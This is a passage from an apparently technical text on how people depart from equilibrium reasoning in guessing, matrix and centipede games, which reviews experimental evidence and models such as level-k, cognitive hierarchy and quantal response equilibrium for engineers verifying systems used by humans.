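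Time and training each led more people to choose the equilibrium number. About 7 per cent of economics undergraduates in Barcelona chose it when they had a week to submit their guess. In groups of game theorists, economists and game theory students, between 20 and 40 per cent did. Because the other players in these groups were also likely to guess low, a low guess made more sense there than in a newspaper contest, where it lost.

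Nagel and colleagues took 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had described the whole chain of reasoning down to the equilibrium of zero. Twenty-one guessed between 0 and 1, and 29 guessed higher because they did not expect everyone else to get that far. But 19 of those 29 still guessed below 10. The winning number was 14.7, so these readers had overestimated how many others would do the same reasoning. Their guesses can all be best responses to what they expected, so the comments are evidence against assumption 2 and not against assumption 1.

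Readers who collected data had more accurate beliefs about what others would guess. Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers reported trying the contest out on other people, such as friends, relatives or school classes. About half of them guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14 per cent of all readers. The winning number fell in that range in all three contests. One of the twenty-one ran the game online with 150 people, found that 14.81 would have won, and entered 14.2, half a point from the winning guess. An engineer who needs to know what people will do in an unfamiliar situation could learn more from a small trial like this than from calculating the equilibrium.

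### Whether people understand the game

In a large group, someone who guesses 33 may understand the game and expect the others to guess at random, or may have misunderstood the rules. With two players, beliefs about the other's guess should matter much less, because the lower number always wins.

Suppose the two guesses are *a* and *b*, with *a* lower. The average is (*a* + *b*)/2, so two thirds of it is (*a* + *b*)/3. This is below the midpoint and therefore closer to *a*, so the lower guess wins. If the guesses are 20 and 50, for example, the target is 23.3 and 20 wins. A guess of zero can never lose, and every other guess is dominated. A player can work this out without considering how the opponent thinks.

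*The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) introduced this version and found that a large majority of players still did not choose zero. Some researchers concluded that people are basically unable to behave strategically. *The control of game form recognition in experiments* (Chou, McConnell and colleagues, 2009) argues instead that many participants do not understand how their choices lead to outcomes and payoffs. In its experiments, whether participants acted strategically depended on how the game was presented. If this explanation is right, the two-person contest measures both how well people understand instructions and how well they reason.

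The two-person result is also weaker evidence against assumption 1 than it first appears. A player who is sure that the opponent will guess at least 30 wins the same prize by guessing 20 as by guessing 0. Guessing 20 is then a best response to that belief, even though it is a dominated strategy. The player has overlooked a safer guess but, given that belief, hasn't given up any expected money.

Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020), in *The one-player guessing game*, eliminated this ambiguity by removing the opponent. Each participant picks two numbers, in effect playing both sides of the two-person contest. The pay for each number falls with its distance from two thirds of the average of the two. Someone who picks 33 and 22, for example, has a target of 18.3 and misses it by 14.7 and 3.7. Both numbers hit the target only if both are zero, so every other pair earns less.

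Most participants misunderstood the structure of even this game. No belief about other people can justify the mistake, so it violates assumption 1, that people choose the best available option. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner also found that people who understood the structure better had more accurate beliefs about other players and responded better to those beliefs. The same misunderstanding can therefore lead people to violate both assumption 1 and assumption 2.

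Confusion can't fully explain the newspaper results, because people who had misread the rules would have no reason to cluster at 33 and 22, and many readers described how they reached those numbers. But an experimenter who sees only that someone guessed 33 can't tell whether they thought carefully about the other players or just took two thirds of the midpoint.

What the engineer of a verified system should do about a user's mistake depends on whether the user misunderstood the system or misjudged the other people using it. A person who misunderstands what a control does may take an action that is not part of any equilibrium, whatever they believe about the other people. The findings of Chou and colleagues suggest that clearer presentation would prevent some of these mistakes. It would help less when someone understands the system but misjudges the other people.

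The usual prize also limits what a beauty contest can show about assumption 1. In a winner-takes-all contest, a losing guess earns nothing, whether it misses the winning number by 2 or by 60. With thousands of entrants, the chance of winning is tiny whatever a person guesses, so a careless guess costs little in expected winnings. These contests therefore can't show how often people make costly mistakes.

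### Testing each layer of belief

*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) presents a test that does not depend on where people start their reasoning. It uses ring games, in which each player's pay depends on their own choice and the choice of the next player round the ring. A simplified ring with three players shows how the test works.

Ann, Ben and Carla each choose left or right. Ann earns money only if she matches Ben, and Ben earns money only if he matches Carla. They play two games that differ only in Carla's payoffs. Whatever Ann does, Carla earns more by choosing left in the first game and right in the second. Everyone can see all the payoffs.

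- **Carla** switches from left to right if she is rational.
- **Ben** switches if he is rational and believes that Carla is rational.
- **Ann** switches if she is rational, believes that Ben is rational, and believes that Ben believes that Carla is rational.

Ben's payoffs are the same in both games. If he doesn't think about Carla's reasons, nothing he considers has changed, so he should make the same choice twice. The same is true of Ann if she thinks about Ben's payoffs but not about Carla's. Kneeland needs to assume only that people make the same choice when nothing they consider has changed, which is much weaker than the assumptions behind other designs. The level-k reading of a beauty contest, for example, requires the experimenter to know that people imagine a level-0 player who guesses 50 on average.

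With a fourth player in the ring, the test can detect one more layer. By having each participant play in every position, Kneeland could estimate how far that person's reasoning went:

| What the person's choices show | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Rational | 93% |
| Rational, and believes that others are rational | 71% |
| Also believes that others believe this (second order) | 44% |
| Also holds beliefs of at least the third order | 22% |

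Each row includes everyone in the rows below it. About 7 per cent therefore did not meet the first condition, and 22 per cent were rational but did not act as if others were.

These figures support a weak form of assumption 1, because nearly everyone chose the better option when it did not depend on what anyone else did. They count strongly against assumption 3, which requires everyone to hold every layer of belief. Suppose we draw five people independently from a population like Kneeland's. The chance that all five are rational is 0.93⁵, or about 70 per cent. The chance that all five also believe that the others are rational is 0.71⁵, or about 18 per cent. A proof that needs only one layer of belief would cover fewer than one such group in five. The other groups might still behave safely, but the proof would not guarantee it.

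The share of people at each level also depends on how the payoff tables look. When experimenters ran ring games again, they found a similar distribution as long as the rows with the largest totals were not the equilibrium choices. When some of the best responses were in rows with low totals and zeros, considerably more people appeared to be at the lowest levels. Some participants apparently chose rows by how they looked, perhaps avoiding any that might pay nothing. The 93 per cent figure may therefore be too high when the best action looks unattractive.

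### Why people stop

Someone who stops after two steps may be unable to go further, or may see no point because they expect the other players to stop too. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) tested the second explanation by changing what people believed about their opponents' sophistication in a contest with *p* = 2/3. Guesses depended heavily on these beliefs. A person's guess may therefore show a lower level of reasoning than they are capable of, because of what they expect from the others.

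*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* tests the first explanation with two kinds of ring game. In one, all the players choose at the same time, and their choices show each person's level. In the other, players choose in sequence, and a person needs one extra step of reasoning to respond in the way that fits their level. People who had stopped early only because of their beliefs about others should manage the extra step, while people at the limit of their ability should fail. More than half of the level-2 and level-3 players had reached their limit, and scores on a test of cognitive ability were consistent with this division.

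The two results are compatible, because some people would reason further against stronger opponents and others couldn't. Information about the other players could change how the first group behaves, but it would not help the second group reason further.

Incentives may also affect how many steps ahead people reason. In the endogenous depth of reasoning model, a person takes another step if the likely benefit seems worth the mental effort, so higher stakes can lead to deeper reasoning. How many of those steps they use depends on how far they expect their opponents to reason. Someone who understands five steps may still make a level-1 guess against people they expect to choose at random. Experiments that varied the payoffs, the opponents and people's beliefs about their opponents' beliefs strongly supported the model.

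If so, laboratory games with small prizes would underestimate how deeply people think when a lot is at stake. The newspaper contests are some evidence against a large effect, since many guesses were still at levels 1 and 2 even though readers could win several hundred dollars and had a week or more to think. However, each reader had a very small chance of winning, so the incentive to think harder may have been weak. A driver has far more at stake than a newspaper reader but may have only a second to decide, and none of these experiments shows whether the higher stakes or the shorter time would matter more.

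### Whether a person's level carries over to other games

People may not have a fixed level that an engineer could measure with a short test and use to predict how they would behave elsewhere. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between them, so knowing which of two people had the higher level in one family did not help to predict which would have it in the other. Direct tests of strategic reasoning did not generally predict people's levels either. Each person's level was fairly consistent from game to game within one family, but not within the other.

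This is a serious objection to treating a level as a stable personal trait. If levels depend on beliefs about opponents, as Agranov and colleagues found, they could well change when a different game leads people to expect different behaviour. Random mistakes would also weaken the correlation, because a level estimated from a few noisy choices will often be wrong.

Group patterns seem more stable than individual levels, at least within the same game. The guesses of German students, Spanish business readers and British investors all clustered near the same few numbers, although the share of equilibrium guesses varied widely with time and training. An engineer replacing the equilibrium assumption with a level-k model would therefore do better to estimate the mix of levels in a population than to assign a level to each user. The estimate should come from people like the system's users, in a situation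 close to the one the proof covers.

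## Matrix games: which models predict first choices

People often fail to best-respond even to the beliefs they report, as in Wolff and Folli's box experiment. A model that predicts first choices therefore has to describe errors as well as beliefs, but the level-k model explains departures from equilibrium by wrong beliefs alone.

Matrix games are better suited to studying errors than beauty contests are. In a matrix game, everyone chooses at the same time and a table lists the payoffs, as in the entry game in the first section. Each option has its own expected payoff, so researchers can check whether people make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more.

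### Noisy choice

**Quantal response** is noisy choice in which people choose better options more often and make costly errors less often than cheap ones. Most researchers use the logit formula for the probability that a player chooses option *a*:

P(*a*) = exp(λ·*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ·*u*(*b*))

Here *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of option *a*, and the sum runs over all the player's options *b*. The precision λ measures how strongly choices follow payoff differences. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player's choices approach an exact best response. With two options and λ = 1, a player chooses the better one 52 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.1 more, 73 per cent if 1 more and 95 per cent if 3 more.

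In a **quantal response equilibrium** (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player responds quantally to the others' actual noisy play. QRE therefore drops assumption 1 (best response) and keeps assumption 2 (correct beliefs), while level-k does the opposite. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) relaxes both assumptions in one two-parameter model, which approximates level-k play at one extreme and QRE at another.

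Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) point out in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the noise can represent mistakes or differences in risk aversion, envy or altruism that the payoff table leaves out. An engineer therefore can't tell from a good fit whether people misjudged their options or wanted something else.

### One game, several predictions

One of Goeree and colleagues' examples shows how the models differ. Rosa chooses up or down and Carl chooses left or right. Each cell lists Rosa's payoff first.

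| | Carl goes left | Carl goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa goes up** | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Rosa goes down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If Carl goes left with probability *p*, Rosa expects 10*p* − 1 from going up and 1 − 2*p* from going down, so up is better by 12*p* − 2. If Rosa goes up with probability *q*, left is better for Carl by 2 − 4*q*.

In a **Nash equilibrium**, both players have to randomise, because whatever fixed choices they make, one of them would want to switch. Each will randomise only if both options are worth the same to them on average, which requires *p* = 1/6 and *q* = 1/2. Rosa's large prize changes only Carl's behaviour. If the 9 were a 1, she would still go up half the time.

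In Nash equilibrium Carl is indifferent and goes left one time in six. Someone who responds quantally chooses each option half the time when indifferent, so Carl would go left more often than that, which makes up the better option for Rosa. In the **quantal response equilibrium (QRE)** with λ = 1, Rosa goes up 76 per cent of the time and Carl goes left 26 per cent. At these frequencies up is worth about 1.15 more to Rosa than down, and right is worth about 1.03 more to Carl than left. Putting these differences into the logit formula gives the same frequencies.

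Suppose that in a level-k model, 32 per cent of players are at level 0, 42 per cent at level 1 and 26 per cent at level 2. Level-0 players choose at random. A level-1 Rosa expects Carl to go left half the time, so she goes up. A level-1 Carl expects Rosa to go up half the time, which makes his options equally good, so he also chooses at random. A level-2 Rosa goes up. A level-2 Carl expects Rosa to go up, so he goes right.

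In the **cognitive hierarchy** model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, each player best-responds to a mixture of all lower levels in their true proportions. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of players at level *k* is e^(−τ)τ^*k*/*k*!, where τ is the average level. With τ = 1.5, 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 2. Rosa goes up at every level above 0, and Carl goes right at every level above 1.

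**Quantal level-k.** Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model has levels 0, 1 and 2, and players at levels 1 and 2 respond quantally. Level-2 players know that level-1 players make errors, though they may misjudge how many. The calculation below assumes they judge this correctly. A quantal cognitive hierarchy adds the same kind of noise to the cognitive hierarchy model.

| Model | Parameters | Rosa goes up | Carl goes left |
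|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | none | 50% | 17% |
| QRE | λ = 1 | 76% | 26% |
| Level-k | shares 32, 42 and 26% | 84% | 37% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | τ = 1.5 | 89% | 28% |
| Quantal level-k | same shares, λ = 1 | 83% | 40% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | τ = 1.12, λ = 1 | 82% | 42% |

All the behavioural models predict that Rosa will usually go for the large prize. Goeree and colleagues cite four laboratory studies of similar games in which raising a player's payoff from an option made that player choose it more often, as these models predict but Nash equilibrium does not. The models' predictions differ more for Carl. He goes left 17 per cent of the time under Nash equilibrium and more than twice as often under a quantal cognitive hierarchy, so if going left were dangerous, an engineer's estimate of the risk would depend on which model they used.

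### Ten data sets compared

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) tested QRE, level-k, cognitive hierarchy, quantal level-k and noisy introspection on ten published data sets. In noisy introspection, players reason about each other without a fixed limit, but each further step is noisier. The data sets contain 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, and in 108 of the games each player had three options.

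Most earlier studies had tested each model on the same data used to set its parameters, which favours models with more parameters. Wright and Leyton-Brown instead divided the games into ten parts, set each model's parameters on nine of them and scored its predictions on the tenth. They did this for each part in turn, and for ten random divisions of the games. No game was in both the training set and the test set at once, although choices by the same person could be. Testing on separate games mattered because a model's rank on the training data matched its rank on the test data only 45 per cent of the time.

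A model's score was the probability it gave to the choices people made. Nash equilibrium on its own would have scored zero because, in 82 per cent of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an option that somebody chose. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that players sometimes choose at random, and estimated how often from the data. Random choice made up well over half of the prediction.

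On the pooled data, the models ranked as follows:

1. quantal level-k
2. level-k and cognitive hierarchy, which did about equally well
3. QRE and noisy introspection
4. Nash equilibrium with random errors.

The models' ranking was less consistent across individual data sets. QRE and noisy introspection predicted better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy on several, but quantal level-k was best or nearly best on most.

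This pattern suggests that limited reasoning and cost-proportional error (making mistakes less often when they would lose more payoff) are separate, since combining them would have added little if either already captured the other. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer had shown in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* that the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of a version of QRE in which players underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown believe that limited reasoning is a real mental process, but they are less confident about cost-proportional error, which may only be a better approximation than assuming that all mistakes are equally likely.

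On average, the best models made each observed choice only about 1.2 times as likely as random choice would. These ratios multiply over the roughly 1,400 choices in each test part, so the test data were about 10^109 times as likely under the winning model, quantal level-k, as under random choice, and about 10^90 times as likely under cognitive hierarchy. The models describe the mix of choices in a group much better than they predict what the next person will do.

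### How many people choose without strategy

Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended τ = 1.5 as a reasonable guess for most games. Wright and Leyton-Brown analysed the pooled data and found a more than 99 per cent probability that τ is between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the recommended value. The introduction to their paper gives a different 99 per cent interval, 0.51 to 0.59, but both intervals are far below 1.5. With τ = 0.73, 48 per cent of players would be at level 0, and Carl, in the game above, would go left 42 per cent of the time rather than 28 per cent.

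Part of this drop may come from the model itself. Cognitive hierarchy players above level 0 never make errors, so the model can account for mistakes only by putting more people at level 0. Quantal level-k models errors separately, and its estimate of the level-0 share is lower but still large. It puts 32 per cent of people at level 0, 42 per cent at level 1 and 26 per cent at level 2. Many earlier studies had assumed that almost no one plays at level 0 and that it exists mainly in other players' beliefs.

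The quantal level-k estimates also had level-2 players oddly seeming to think that level-1 players were much noisier than they were, with a precision of 0.05 instead of 0.16 (for payoffs in US cents). Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players were responding to a mixture of level-1 and level-0 players, which would look like a very noisy level 1. They tried 29 variants of the model and recommend a quantal cognitive hierarchy with only two parameters, a precision of λ = 0.20 and τ = 1.12. It predicted new games better than the original five-parameter quantal level-k model. At this precision, a strategic player who believes that one of two options is worth 10 cents more chooses it 88 per cent of the time.

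### Ninety thousand choices

The ten data sets mostly contain games that researchers chose to make a point. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) used computer-generated games instead. The study recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in the United States, each of whom played 20 two-by-two games online. Players faced a new opponent in every game and learned no results until the end. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, with each point worth one cent, and one randomly drawn game determined the bonus.

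Zhu and colleagues used 1,208 games, which they count as 2,416 because each has two roles. They left out games with no equilibrium in fixed choices, so their data include no games like Rosa and Carl's.

To judge the models, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the payoffs alone what share of people would choose each option. The network has no built-in assumptions about how people reason, so its accuracy shows roughly how much of people's behaviour the payoffs can predict. A model's **completeness** is its improvement over random choice divided by the network's, so random choice scores 0 per cent and the network scores 100 per cent.

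The table gives the published completeness figures. The last column is the typical (root-mean-square) gap between predicted and actual shares, calculated from the squared errors in the preprint by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024).

| Model | Completeness | Typical gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0% | 30 |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40 |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% | 15 |
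| Level 2 with noise, beliefs about others' noise, and risk aversion | 86% | 13 |
| Level 1 with risk aversion, where noise varies by game | 91% | 12 |
| Level 2 with risk aversion, where noise and beliefs about others' noise vary by game | 96% | 10 |
| Mixture of levels, where levels, noise and beliefs all vary by game | 97% | 10 |
| Neural network | 100% | 9 |

The 22 per cent for Nash equilibrium overstates its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues usually average two measures of accuracy, but for Nash they used only the one that measures how well predictions rise and fall with behaviour. On squared error, Nash equilibrium did worse than predicting random choice, because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same option. If 60 per cent choose that option, the Nash prediction of 100 per cent is off by 40 points, while the random-choice prediction of 50 per cent is off by 10.

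A simple model with one step of reasoning, noise and a preference for safer options comes close to the network's accuracy. Adding more steps of reasoning helped little in these small games. In the preprint, QRE and level 2 both reached 86 per cent once they included risk aversion and beliefs about others' noise. The data are strong evidence against exact equilibrium play, but they can't show whether people stop after two steps or reason all the way to a noisy equilibrium.

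The neural network's predictions are probably close to the best possible, because only about 39 choices were recorded for each role in each game. With so few, chance alone can move the observed share of players choosing an action by about 8 percentage points.

### Noise depends on the game

The models that scored above 90 per cent use one formula for all games but let its parameters vary with the payoffs. A second neural network takes the payoff table as input and sets the precision for that game, which is how reliably players respond to payoff differences. This raised the level-1 model's score from 82 to 91 per cent, which means that people respond much more reliably in some games than in others.

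To find out which games are hard, Zhu and colleagues compared the estimated noise with a list of features that anyone can calculate from a payoff table. They used a regression method that drops features with little predictive value, and combined the rest into a complexity index. In the preprint, these features had the largest effects:

- People were less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff.
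- They were noisier when their own best possible payoff was larger than the opponent's and, to a lesser degree, when it was large in itself.
- They were noisier when their own payoffs varied more, and when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning.
- They were noisier when comparing their options involved more trade-offs. If up pays 20 or 10 and down pays 10 or 20, depending on the opponent, each option is better in one case. If up pays 20 either way and down pays 10, there is nothing to weigh.

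Zhu and colleagues then tested the index on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. In games with a high index, choices followed expected payoffs less closely, and people took longer to decide and were less sure they had chosen well. But the index's correlations with decision time and uncertainty were only 0.23 and 0.24, and it explained about a third of the variation in estimated noise between the original games. An engineer can use it to identify situations that are likely to produce more errors, but not to predict how many.

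A precision estimated from easy games would therefore overstate how reliable people are in hard ones. People may respond almost optimally to a warning screen with one obviously better option, while the same people respond much more noisily in a merge where the best move depends on the other driver.

### Whether any behaviour could contradict QRE

A good fit is evidence for a model only if the model could have fitted badly. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that QRE can match any behaviour in a single game, as long as people choose every option at least sometimes. The proof assumes that the modeller is free to choose how the errors are distributed.

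Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with one person and two options worth 1 and 2. The person judges the better option correctly, but overrates the worse one by 2 nine times out of ten and underrates it by 18 otherwise. The errors average zero, yet the person picks the worse option 90 per cent of the time. Correlated errors can produce the same result even if they have the same distribution for both options.

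Their reply is regular QRE, which restricts how people respond instead of how the errors are distributed. It requires four things:

1. Every option has some chance of being the one a player picks.
2. Small changes in expected payoffs cause only small changes in choice probabilities.
3. Raising an option's expected payoff makes a player more likely to choose it.
4. A player chooses an option with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

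In Rosa and Carl's game, these conditions rule out five sixths of the possible outcomes. Rosa must go up at least half the time, and Carl must go left between one sixth and one half of the time. Regular QRE also predicts that Rosa will go up more often if her prize grows, so behaviour in this game could contradict regular QRE. But every other prediction in the table for this game falls in the same region, with Nash equilibrium at its corner. A result inside the region would therefore not show that QRE is better than a cognitive hierarchy.

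Haile and colleagues recommend testing QRE across related games while assuming that the error distribution stays the same or changes only in limited ways. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, did this by varying the payoffs in games like Rosa and Carl's. Under the usual assumptions of logit errors and no risk aversion, they rejected QRE for 70 per cent of participants. When they allowed each person a flexible error distribution and attitude to risk, they rejected it for only 30 per cent. The flexible test almost always rejected QRE for simulated players who used level-k reasoning, so the lower rejection rate is not just a result of the test accepting any behaviour.

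Hoelzemann and colleagues' estimates are strong evidence against the logit formula itself. People made more very small and extremely large errors than the formula predicts, and fewer moderate ones. An engineer who used the formula could therefore underestimate how often people make the largest errors. People also tended to choose whichever option was at the top of the screen.

### What happens when the stakes change

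Logit predictions depend on the size of the payoffs. If every payoff in Rosa and Carl's game were ten times larger and λ stayed at 1, Rosa would go up 54 per cent of the time instead of 76, and Carl would go left 17 per cent instead of 26. The Nash equilibrium would not change, because the game is strategically the same.

The precision λ depends on the units of the payoffs, so a value of λ for payoffs in cents has to become 100λ for payoffs in dollars if the predictions are to stay the same. Wright and Leyton-Brown converted all ten data sets to cents so that they could estimate precision consistently. If the stakes themselves rise and λ stays the same, the formula predicts that people will make fewer mistakes. Goeree and colleagues doubt that this holds over large ranges of payoffs. They argue that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of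 dollars. They cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which choices stayed just as variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred.

For positive payoffs, Goeree and colleagues suggest a power law, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its expected payoff raised to some power. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged. Adding 10 to every payoff changes them, but doesn't change the probabilities the logit formula gives. Experiments are needed to determine which formula suits a given situation.

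The problem is worse in verification, where the payoffs may not be amounts of money. A precision estimated from games played for cents has no meaning in a model that gives a driver 1 for arriving and 0 for not arriving. The engineer would have to estimate it again from the choices of people pursuing that goal.

### What level-0 players do

Players at level 1 and above respond, directly or indirectly, to what they expect from level 0, so changing the assumption about level 0 can change every prediction. Suppose level-0 players go for the highest payoff they can see instead of choosing at random. In the level-k example, a level-0 Rosa goes up for the 9. A level-1 Carl expects this and goes right, so a level-2 Rosa goes down. With the same share of players at each level, Carl goes left 16 per cent of the time instead of 37.

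Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, searched for a better starting point using the same ten data sets. Their recommended version mixes random choice with four simple rules:

- choose the option with the highest possible payoff
- choose the option whose worst payoff is highest
- choose an option that could lead to the most equal outcome
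- choose the option that would be best if the other player did the same.

None of these four rules requires a player to think about what the other player wants. The fairness rule had the largest weight. Adding the rules greatly improved the predictions of level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal cognitive hierarchy, and made the three models much closer in accuracy.

But the estimated share of level-0 players depended on the rules the model assumed they followed. It was 37 per cent both with random choice and with these four rules. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added versions of the rules that also accounted for the size of each payoff, the estimate rose to 65 per cent and predictions improved slightly. "Level 0" is therefore partly a label for whatever the rest of the model doesn't explain, and the share of people assigned to it doesn't directly measure how many fail to think strategically.

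Level-0 behaviour may also depend on how a game looks. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe work by Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden on three games in which all the options were strategically equivalent. If level-0 players responded only to payoffs, they should have behaved the same way in all three. The results were inconsistent with the joint assumption that level-0 behaviour and the mix of levels stayed the same across the games. In a real system, the colour or position of a button may also affect choices, and a model fitted to plain payoff tables would not capture this effect.

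### What a verifier can take from a fitted model

A fitted model can estimate how often a group of people will choose each option in situations like those in its data. The models in this section were fitted to two-player games with small stakes, simultaneous choices and no feedback. Even for such games, Wright and Leyton-Brown advise refitting the parameters for each application, because populations differ.

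Zhu and colleagues' best interpretable model was typically off by about 10 percentage points, though part of that error was due to chance. If such a model predicts that 5 per cent of people will make a dangerous choice, an engineer can't assume that the true figure is below 10 per cent. The error could also be larger in games unlike those sampled.

An average frequency also does not limit what one person will do. Suppose 10 per cent of choices at a junction are dangerous. Every driver may have the same 10 per cent chance each time, in which case a driver who passes 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of making at least one dangerous choice. Or a tenth of drivers may always choose dangerously and the others never, in which case a randomly picked driver has a 10 per cent chance of making one, however often they pass. Wright and Leyton-Brown's method does not track individuals from game to game,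 and Zhu and colleagues studied differences between games rather than between people. An engineer would need repeated choices by the same people to tell these two cases apart.

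## Centipede games: whether people reason backward from the end

Experiments with guessing games and matrix games can't test assumption 4, that people still respond optimally after a mistake or a surprise, because each player chooses only once. Testing it requires a game in which players take turns, such as the centipede game. Robert Rosenthal proposed this game in 1981 to show how implausible the results of backward induction can be. At each turn, a player either takes the larger of two amounts of money, which ends the game, or passes. The name comes from a version with 100 moves.

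### The four-move game

McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first experiment, described in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Their shortest game starts with 40 cents in one pot and 10 cents in the other, and each pass doubles both. The payoffs below come from *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*.

| How the game ends | Red gets | Blue gets |
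|---|---|---|
| Red takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Blue takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Red takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Blue takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Backward induction starts at move 4, where Blue takes because $3.20 is more than $1.60. Red expects this and takes at move 3, for $1.60 rather than $0.80. Blue therefore takes at move 2, for $0.80 rather than $0.40, and Red takes at move 1, for $0.40 rather than $0.20. The players get $0.50 in total, although they could have had $8.

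In the first section's entry game, Nash equilibrium allowed an outcome that subgame-perfect equilibrium ruled out. In the centipede game, an engineer would get the same prediction from either definition, that Red takes at move 1. If the players knew that the game would end at some later point, whoever moved just before then would do better to take.

### What people did

The 138 participants were students at Caltech and Pasadena City College. Each Red played each Blue in the session exactly once. Some sessions used a six-move game, and one used a four-move game with payoffs four times as large. The table shows the share of games that ended at each move.

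| Game | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | Nobody took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves | 7% | 36% | 37% | 15% | – | – | 5% |
| Four moves, high stakes | 15% | 37% | 32% | 11% | – | – | 5% |
| Six moves | 1% | 6% | 20% | 38% | 25% | 8% | 1% |

Only 37 of the 662 games ended at move 1. One person took at every opportunity, and nine passed at every opportunity. Higher stakes doubled the share of games that ended at move 1, but 85 per cent of the high-stakes games still continued. Games played later in a session also tended to end sooner, a kind of learning discussed in the section on repeated play.

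Passing was profitable. One participant earned $75 in less than an hour. Someone who took 40 cents in each of ten games would have earned $7, including $3 for showing up.

### Why passing can be a best response

Suppose Red thinks that Blue will take at move 2 with probability *q*. Taking at move 1 gives Red $0.40. Passing, then taking at move 3 if Blue also passes, gives Red an average of 0.20*q* + 1.60(1 − *q*) dollars, which is more than $0.40 whenever *q* is below six sevenths. Because the pots double each time, the same threshold applies at moves 2 and 3, so at any move before the last, a player who cares only about average earnings should pass if the other player has more than a one-in-seven chance (about 14 per cent) of passing next.

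In the ordinary four-move games, about 61 per cent of Blues passed at move 2, 35 per cent of Reds passed at move 3 and 25 per cent of Blues passed at move 4. All three rates are well above the 14 per cent needed for passing to earn more on average than taking. A selfish player with accurate beliefs would therefore have passed at every move except the last. By this standard, players who took at moves 1, 2 or 3 made a mistake, unless they preferred a smaller but certain payment.

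This agrees with the theory. The economist Robert Aumann showed that common knowledge of rationality implies that the first player takes at once, but that rationality alone does not. Philip Reny added that players can't maintain a common belief in rationality after a pass at move 1, because the pass contradicts it, so Blue has no firm basis for predicting what Red will do at move 3.

But accurate beliefs can explain passing only if some people pass for other reasons, including at move 4, where passing costs Blue $1.60. Researchers have proposed three such reasons: concern for the other player, mistakes and limited reasoning.

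### Concern for the other player

Passing at move 4 costs Blue $1.60 and earns Red an extra $5.60. This is worthwhile for Blue if Blue values an extra dollar for Red at 29 cents or more. McKelvey and Palfrey explained passing by supposing that a few players are altruists who always pass, and that the others know this.

Even a few altruists can change what selfish players do. Suppose 5 per cent of players are altruists, everyone knows this, and nobody makes mistakes. The four-move game then has an equilibrium in which players behave as follows:

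- At move 1, every Red passes.
- At move 2, 35 per cent of Blues pass: all the altruists and about a third of the selfish players.
- At move 3, one Red in seven passes.
- At move 4, only altruists pass.

Selfish Blues who pass at move 2 are imitating altruists. Most selfish Blues take at that move, so a pass raises the probability that Blue is an altruist from 5 per cent to one in seven. At that probability, a selfish Red gains the same on average from passing at move 3 as from taking. Allowing for 5 per cent of altruists therefore changes the prediction for move 1 from always taking to always passing.

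McKelvey and Palfrey's model, which also included random errors, fitted their data well. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) tested the model in *An Experimental Study of Constant-Sum Centipede Games* by removing altruists' reason to pass. In their version, the pots start equal and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. If each pot starts with 16 points and Red takes at once, both players get 16. If Red passes, Blue can take 20 and leave Red 12. If Blue passes too, Red can take 23 and leave Blue 9.

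Passing doesn't increase the total in this game, and it makes the split less equal. Altruists gain nothing by passing, and people who care about fairness should take at once. More than half the games still continued past the first move, though players then took much sooner than in the growing game. Altruism can't explain these passes, so Fey and colleagues looked for an explanation that would cover both games.

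### Mistakes

They preferred to explain this with quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the model of noisy choice from the previous section. McKelvey and Palfrey later adapted QRE to sequential games. In their adapted version, a player compares taking with passing at each move, allowing for mistakes that both players may make later.

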